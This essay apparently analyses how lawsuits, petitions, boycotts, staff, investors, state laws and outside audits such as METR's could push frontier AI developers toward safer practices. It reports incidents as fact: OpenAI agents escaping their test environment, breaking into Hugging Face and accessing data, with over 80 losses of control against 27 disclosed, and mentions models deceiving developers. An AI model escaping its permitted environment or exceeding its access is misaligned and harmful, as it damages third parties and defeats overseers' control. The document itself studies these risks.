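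The recent incidents are stronger evidence because they have already happened. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and broke into another company's platform. The complaint also describes a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The incidents named at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the case against Google, Meta and SpaceX may be harder to make.

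The plaintiffs have a difficult case because no law forbids a company to develop superintelligence. They need a judge to find that doing so breaks some general duty, such as the duty not to create a public nuisance. They are also asking one state court to halt a national industry, and judges in such cases can decline to decide economic policy questions that they think belong to legislators. The groups can reply that legislators have had years to act, and that a judge could order something narrower than a full freeze, such as a ban on running agents that can reach the open internet.

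None of the companies immediately commented to ABC News. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, so it is far too early to judge the result. The freeze is the most expensive concession anyone has sought from these companies, and parental controls cost OpenAI almost nothing by comparison. Under Baron and Diermeier's formula, a company will refuse the freeze unless the expected harm from refusing is enormous.

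Public Citizen's members can help pay for a case that may take years, but the group has not relied on them to hold large street protests.

### The petition against Anthropic's share offering

A week after the lawsuit, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Campaigners had tried to cut off the money with a petition, *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts*. It asked banks, large investors and public pension officials to boycott the offering, pause all investment in AI and data centres, and pledge not to rescue AI companies with public or retirement money. It named the chief executives of JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. Its sponsors included Americans for Financial Reform and the American Association of University Professors, a membership organisation whose members' pensions are at stake.

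The petition made the banks an indirect target, but they were earning fees from the sale and had other clients eager to buy. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution over the offering. This was a milder request, which a pension trustee could grant without taking a political side.

On 19 November, protesters from at least nine groups, including Climate Defiance, the AIDS campaign group ACT UP and the city's Democratic Socialists, gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York (Hendrix, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, 2026). Police led away a demonstrator who had sat down at the entrance. Around a hundred more people protested at Anthropic's San Francisco offices (Digital Journal, *We don’t want to die*, 2026).

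The New York protesters objected to AI's effects on jobs, hospitals, the climate, surveillance and pensions. One organiser, James Inniss of New York Communities for Change, said that Anthropic was a threat, "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". Bryce Rogers of Resisting Automated Disempowerment was more concerned with safety practices. He complained that the sale was going ahead without enough information about the technology's risks, and wanted more regulation and transparency.

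These arguments can undermine each other with investors. If AI is a bubble, a cautious fund should stay away, but AI powerful enough to escape human control may also be very profitable until it does, so a fund that cares only about returns might want to buy.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's offering went ahead at $83 a share and raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Campaigners would have needed to deter more than $800 million of investment to reduce the proceeds by 1 per cent. *拿下史上最大IPO，谁有权定义AI安全边界？* (新京报, 2026), a commentary in a Beijing newspaper, noted that the shares rose about 17 per cent on the first day, but that the market had earlier talked of a $2 trillion valuation. It blamed the shortfall mainly on doubts about Anthropic itself. Investors' worries about the cost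 of data centres, which the commentary also mentions, are at least as likely an explanation, and there is no sign that the petition affected the price.

The general hostility to AI did reach investors in another form. Gizmodo covered a report that Anthropic was telling prospective investors about a public backlash against AI. SpaceX's prospectus earlier in the year did not appear to discuss opposition to AI itself. Companies must tell investors about serious business risks, so Anthropic's warning was a legal precaution, not a concession.

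### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit without a mass membership, attacked Anthropic's reputation for caution. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company".

Anyone could sign the statement online. About 430 people had done so by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 on 24 November. That is far fewer than the 47,000 people who opposed Clipper by email in 1994. The statement relied on who signed it, and Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, lists the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Safety researchers signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded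 a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

Careful wording helped these people agree. The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which someone who opposes AI regulation can sign. In its own announcement, the Center for AI Safety instead accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement asks the public to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but doesn't ask Anthropic to do anything in particular, so it will be very hard to judge whether any change the company makes matches the demand.

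The Center for AI Safety had a more specific complaint it could have turned into a demand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, had committed the company to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. If the Center had called for Anthropic to restore it, journalists and investors would have had a simple question to ask the company, though some signatories would presumably have refused to support the call.

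Anthropic had already answered similar criticism in September. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and to the same scaling policy, which it said set out when to slow development. The reply was fair about the tests, which Anthropic does carry out and publish, but it did not address the critics' complaint that the company had weakened the part of the policy about slowing down.

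### What one resignation did

In September, Anthropic was replying to a single researcher, Jacob Coxon, who announced on 9 September 2026 that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that two of his former colleagues then supported him publicly while still working at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human aims. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

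Within days of Coxon's post, the heads of several frontier developers had called for the industry to slow down. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention after the post, which the executives' calls increased. These calls are the closest developers have come to conceding what PauseAI wants, but they reach only the first level, a public statement. They also came two months before the lawsuit, the petition and the Center for AI Safety's statement, so none of these can have caused them.

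Coxon's resignation and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July are more plausible causes. Executives may also have wanted to slow their competitors, or to look responsible before selling shares. PauseAI had spent three years asking for a slowdown and had made the idea familiar, but its influence on the executives is impossible to trace.

As in the Dragonfly case, the insider gave outside campaigners material they could not have produced themselves. The petition against the share offering began by noting that Anthropic was going public even though its chief executive had called for a slower pace. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, so Anthropic could repeat his call while continuing to develop new models until its competitors agreed to stop.

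## Could the same levers change frontier AI safety practices?

In 2026 two leading developers changed their safety practices in opposite directions, and no campaign clearly caused either change. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

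Nobody had campaigned for Anthropic to weaken its promise, and it most likely did so because of competition. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's October share filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

OpenAI was under more outside pressure. Its agents had broken into another company's platform in July, and California's attorney general announced an investigation in September. Both may have made managers more careful, but the poor test results are enough to explain the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay was short.

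### Consumers

If a boycott led a million people to cancel a $20 monthly plan, developers would lose $240 million a year. That is about 0.24 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year), which had reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Revenue growth would soon hide the loss. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier developers' revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Even if revenue now only triples each year, two companies earning $100 billion would add $240 million of annualised revenue in less than a day.

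Many people are willing to protest against technology companies. *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 398 American web users and found that 30 per cent were protesting against at least one of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Another 19 per cent were interested in doing so. In a 2017 survey only 9 per cent reported protesting, but the questions were different, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. The figures are also self-reported, and they include people who merely installed an ad blocker as well as people who stopped using a product. Ad blockers do nothing to a company that relies on subscriptions.

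The main obstacles in that survey were losing touch with friends and having no alternative product. Neither applies much to chatbots, because someone who leaves ChatGPT loses no social network and can open an account with a competitor in minutes. That makes a boycott easy to join, but the money then goes to another frontier developer, whose safety practices may be no better. A boycott would reward caution only if customers could tell which developer was more careful, for instance from a ranking.

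### Business customers

Developers also sell to software firms, banks, hospitals and governments, which build the models into their own products or buy accounts for their staff. As a hypothetical example, 500 organisations each spending $2 million a year would bring in $1 billion, as much as about 4.2 million individual subscribers paying $20 a month.

These customers usually ask for things that protect their own interests, such as data privacy, reliable service, low prices and legal cover if the model infringes copyright. Few have a reason to ask how a developer tests unreleased models. A big customer can also press for fewer restrictions. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks Anthropic described to investors.

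Customers' interests are closer to the public's when the product is an AI agent. A bank that lets an agent into its systems wants it to do only what it is authorised to do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Membership organisations could influence AI developers through the public bodies that buy from them. American students once persuaded universities to favour computer makers that traced the source of their minerals. Teachers' unions could similarly ask school districts to buy only from developers that disclose incidents and admit outside auditors. Many buyers already send suppliers a security questionnaire, so adding a few questions would take little work, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to answer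 in writing.

### Staff

Staff have more influence over safety practices than customers do because staff carry out those practices. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Google's staff united against Project Maven around one demand, that the company end the contract, but these employees have no such shared demand.

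They were also debating whether their companies should keep future models for internal use only. That could leave much of the danger in place. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, before any customer was involved, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A campaign that asks a developer only to withhold a release may therefore change little.

Skilled researchers have long had unusual bargaining power. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, advising them to "vote with their feet" because they were so scarce. Even a small group can be enough to get a response from an institution. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would refuse all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared it was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

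AI may weaken this lever by doing more of the research. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for that speed-up, so developers still need their staff for now.

Anthropic's employees also have power as shareholders. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust was set up to help keep it to its public mission. The founders can overrule the trust, but Mowshowitz notes that they need employees' votes to do so. Employees could withhold those votes if the trust was defending a safety rule they cared about. However, their shares also give them a financial reason to avoid a public dispute.

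### Investors

Campaigners will struggle to cut off Anthropic's funding. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It then sold more than $81 billion of shares. Investors may gain leverage later, because Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and its cash and the proceeds of the sale would cover only about a quarter of that. The rest must come from revenue, loans or more shares.

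Campaigners can gain little from shareholder votes, because the founders have a special class of share that should let them run the company indefinitely. Founders also dominate the voting at Google, Meta and SpaceX. A resolution could still make managers answer a question in public, as resolutions at Amazon did over face recognition.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing still played down the danger, because it mentioned extinction only briefly and treated the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary business problem. Both descriptions can be right, since companies include such warnings mainly as a legal precaution.

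Going public gives campaigners one new opening, because securities law punishes a listed company that misleads investors about something important. A campaign group that finds an undisclosed safety failure can now take it to shareholders' lawyers as well as journalists, and a company that fears both is less likely to hide the failure.

### Law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Public Citizen and three other groups had sued five developers under the Unfair Competition Law four days earlier. Their case cannot have prompted Bonta's, because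 he had already subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September.

Bonta is in a much stronger position than the campaign groups. Unlike them, a public prosecutor does not have to show a loss of money or property. Bonta's office also had the power to demand information that no campaign group could have discovered from outside. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public of only 27 such incidents.

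OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. His reply is fair about the escapes, since Anthropic has reported unintended actions by its own agents, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only a third of the escapes.

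The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company. If a judge counted the 80 incidents as violations, the total would be $400,000, or less than ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. A judge could instead count each person misled, as California's Supreme Court did in a 1973 case about door-to-door salesmen. A million people would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. But the state can do more through the court orders it wants, which would require OpenAI to end the practices and hand over any profits from them.

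Three states have also passed laws specifically about frontier developers. The dates and duties in this table come from summaries by the trade news site The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| State law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
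| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Submit to annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

These laws set minimum standards that campaigns can help to enforce. A group can compare what a developer does with the framework it has published and report any breach to the state, as the Midas Project did in February over OpenAI's coding model. Fines alone won't deter developers, since New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic was earning about every eight minutes in September. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would do more damage.

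Campaigns can also try to raise minimum standards. Under SB 53, as California's legislature passed it in 2025, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents would probably fall outside both categories. The reports also go to the state's emergency office, not to the public. Campaigners could ask developers to publish every incident in which an agent acted outside its permitted environment, even if nobody was hurt.

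Large memberships are most useful for lobbying legislators, who need votes. The AFL-CIO has helped defend state AI laws from a federal override, and its members can ask state legislators for a wider definition of an incident or an earlier start to audits.

### Outside inspection

AI companies control inspectors' access to frontier models, as Apple and Foxconn controlled access to the factories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had some of the best access so far. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal training figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

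METR studied whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If it is, each new model arrives sooner, leaving less time to test it. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that earlier pace.

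METR chose its own methods and conclusions for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR had kept the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its findings, but readers still had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

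Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details had commercial value and might help competitors to speed up. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but not to showing them to a government, since legislators could read them without giving them to competitors. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Members of a large organisation could ask their representatives for this.

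METR's access has varied by project. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement that gave it ten business days with the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. Because METR was unpaid, it avoided the conflict of interest that the Fair Labor Association had when it took Apple's money, but it still depended on Anthropic's goodwill to be invited again.

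Even limited inspection has found mistakes. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little danger of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

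METR published its last two reviews on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing and subject suggest that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic's lawyers had a separate reason to be careful just before the company sold its shares.

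### What makes safety practices different

Most earlier campaigns, including the parents' lawsuits over chatbots, could point to people who had already been hurt. Many of the harms that safety practices are meant to prevent have not happened, and courts and the public respond more slowly to possible harm than to actual injuries. The break-in at Hugging Face helps campaigners because it is a small, documented example of the larger failure they fear.

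Outsiders also can't see the practices. Masaar could test Egypt's blocked websites and Amnesty could examine a journalist's phone, but no outside laboratory can examine a model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model may help build its successor for months while the public is still discussing the previous release. Campaigners therefore depend on employees, inspectors and subpoenas for information even more than they did over Dragonfly.

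The demands are also technical. Anyone can check whether Apple has named its cobalt refiners, but it is harder to tell whether AI has doubled the speed of research. METR had to choose how to combine many benchmarks to estimate the speedup, and its estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other reasonable assumptions, so a developer can honestly dispute almost any figure in that range.

A firm that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors with newer models. Anthropic told investors that it would fall behind its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. In terms of Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm that slowed down alone would give up a very large profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month halt would cost a developer $20 billion if competitors carried on, but only $3 billion if everyone stopped. A campaign that could do $5 billion of damage would not persuade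 that developer to halt alone, but the developer might agree to a halt that bound all of them.

This is a strong reason to target the whole industry, through legislation or by suing several developers together. An agreement among the companies could be challenged under antitrust law, which the Federal Trade Commission has already used against advertising agencies for setting a common standard. A law would avoid that problem for the companies it covers.

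### Five demands compared

A campaign for safer practices must first choose what to ask for. The table compares five demands, and its ratings are estimates.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders check it? | Likeliest lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Low | They can see that it exists, but not whether staff follow it | State law, helped by rankings |
| Public incident reports | Moderate: bad publicity and lawsuits | With difficulty, since only the company knows what it left out | State law and subpoenas |
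| Outside audit, with a right to publish | Moderate: staff time and some risk to secrets | Fairly easily, if auditors disclose what they could not see | State law and business customers |
| Staff protections | Low | They can read the contracts, but retaliation is harder to prove | Staff, unions and state law |
| Binding halt at a set threshold | Very high while rivals continue | With difficulty, since the company measures its own progress | A law that covers every rival |

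A published framework is the easiest demand for campaigners to win and for a developer to weaken later, as Anthropic's change in February showed. Campaigners would gain more by asking for a notice period, which would require a developer to publish any weakening and its reasons a few months before the change takes effect. Critics could then object before the old rule lapsed.

Incident reports are riskier for developers because each one may bring a lawsuit or bad press, so a voluntary promise to publish them would be unreliable. OpenAI's figures of 27 and more than 80 show how far a public count can differ from what a company knows, although its definition of an incident may explain part of the gap. A useful demand would define an incident, set a deadline and require a senior executive's signature.

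Staff protections are inexpensive, and they are valuable because they make a company's other promises easier to check. If employees can safely tell a regulator about an incident missing from the company's public list, the company has a reason to include it. California already protects some whistleblowers. A campaign could ask developers to extend that protection to staff elsewhere, and to release departing employees from agreements that stop them criticising the company. A union would be well suited to negotiating these terms, though few people at these companies belong to one.

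Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028, so developers asked to start earlier would be bringing forward a cost they must pay anyway. The audit's terms matter more than its start date. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already has one good term, which lets METR disclose that a redaction has affected its findings. A better version would also send the unredacted report to a regulator and let auditors test the models that staff use inside the company.

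A binding halt would do the most if it worked, but it is the hardest to specify. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. If a rule had required a halt at two, a difference of 0.03 would have decided whether Anthropic had to stop, and Anthropic, which stood to lose billions, would have done the measuring. A workable rule would need someone outside the company to measure, and would have to specify whether the halt covered training, internal use or only release, and who could end it.

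### Could campaigns make things worse?

Campaigners may end up punishing developers for being open. Anthropic gave METR access, and critics then used METR's findings against the company. A developer that gives no outsiders access leaves its critics much less to quote. If developers expect each concession to bring a larger demand, they may resist from the start, as Baron and Diermeier's model predicts. They could do so by recording fewer incidents or refusing inspectors.

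Campaigns could also weaken the developers that listen to them. Public pressure works best on a company that cares about its reputation with American customers, employees and legislators. If such a company slows down and others do not, more of the world's most capable models will come from developers who care less about safety, some of them in countries where these campaigns have no influence. Anthropic's case for staying near the frontier of AI development depends on this argument, which may be correct even though it serves the company's interests.

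Developers could also satisfy the campaign instead of reducing the risk, much as Foxconn earned a near-perfect score while still breaking the law on overtime. A developer could publish a long framework, pass a narrow audit and become harder to criticise. Warnings about AI's power may even help it raise money, because investors can take a claim that a model is too dangerous to release as a sign that it is valuable.

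The fear that campaigns will let a worse company take the lead is a serious objection to demanding that one company halt, but a weak one to demanding incident reports or staff protections, which take little time away from building models and give competitors little to copy. No campaign has yet measurably slowed a frontier developer, so the fear remains hypothetical.

The danger of punishing openness is more immediate, but campaigners can reduce it by making the same demand of every large developer on the same day. They can also give the lowest score in a ranking to any company that refuses all inspection. Amnesty and the Enough Project did something similar when they scored silent companies on whatever those companies had published. Campaigners can also publicly praise a developer for doing something right, which is a reward in Baron and Diermeier's sense and takes a membership organisation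 almost no money or effort.

Rankings alone can't ensure that developers disclose incidents, because a developer might prefer a low score to a lawsuit based on its own disclosures. Legislators could remove much of the fear of being sued by punishing concealed incidents far more heavily than reported ones. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had more to lose by leaving out some of its 80 incidents than by publishing them all.
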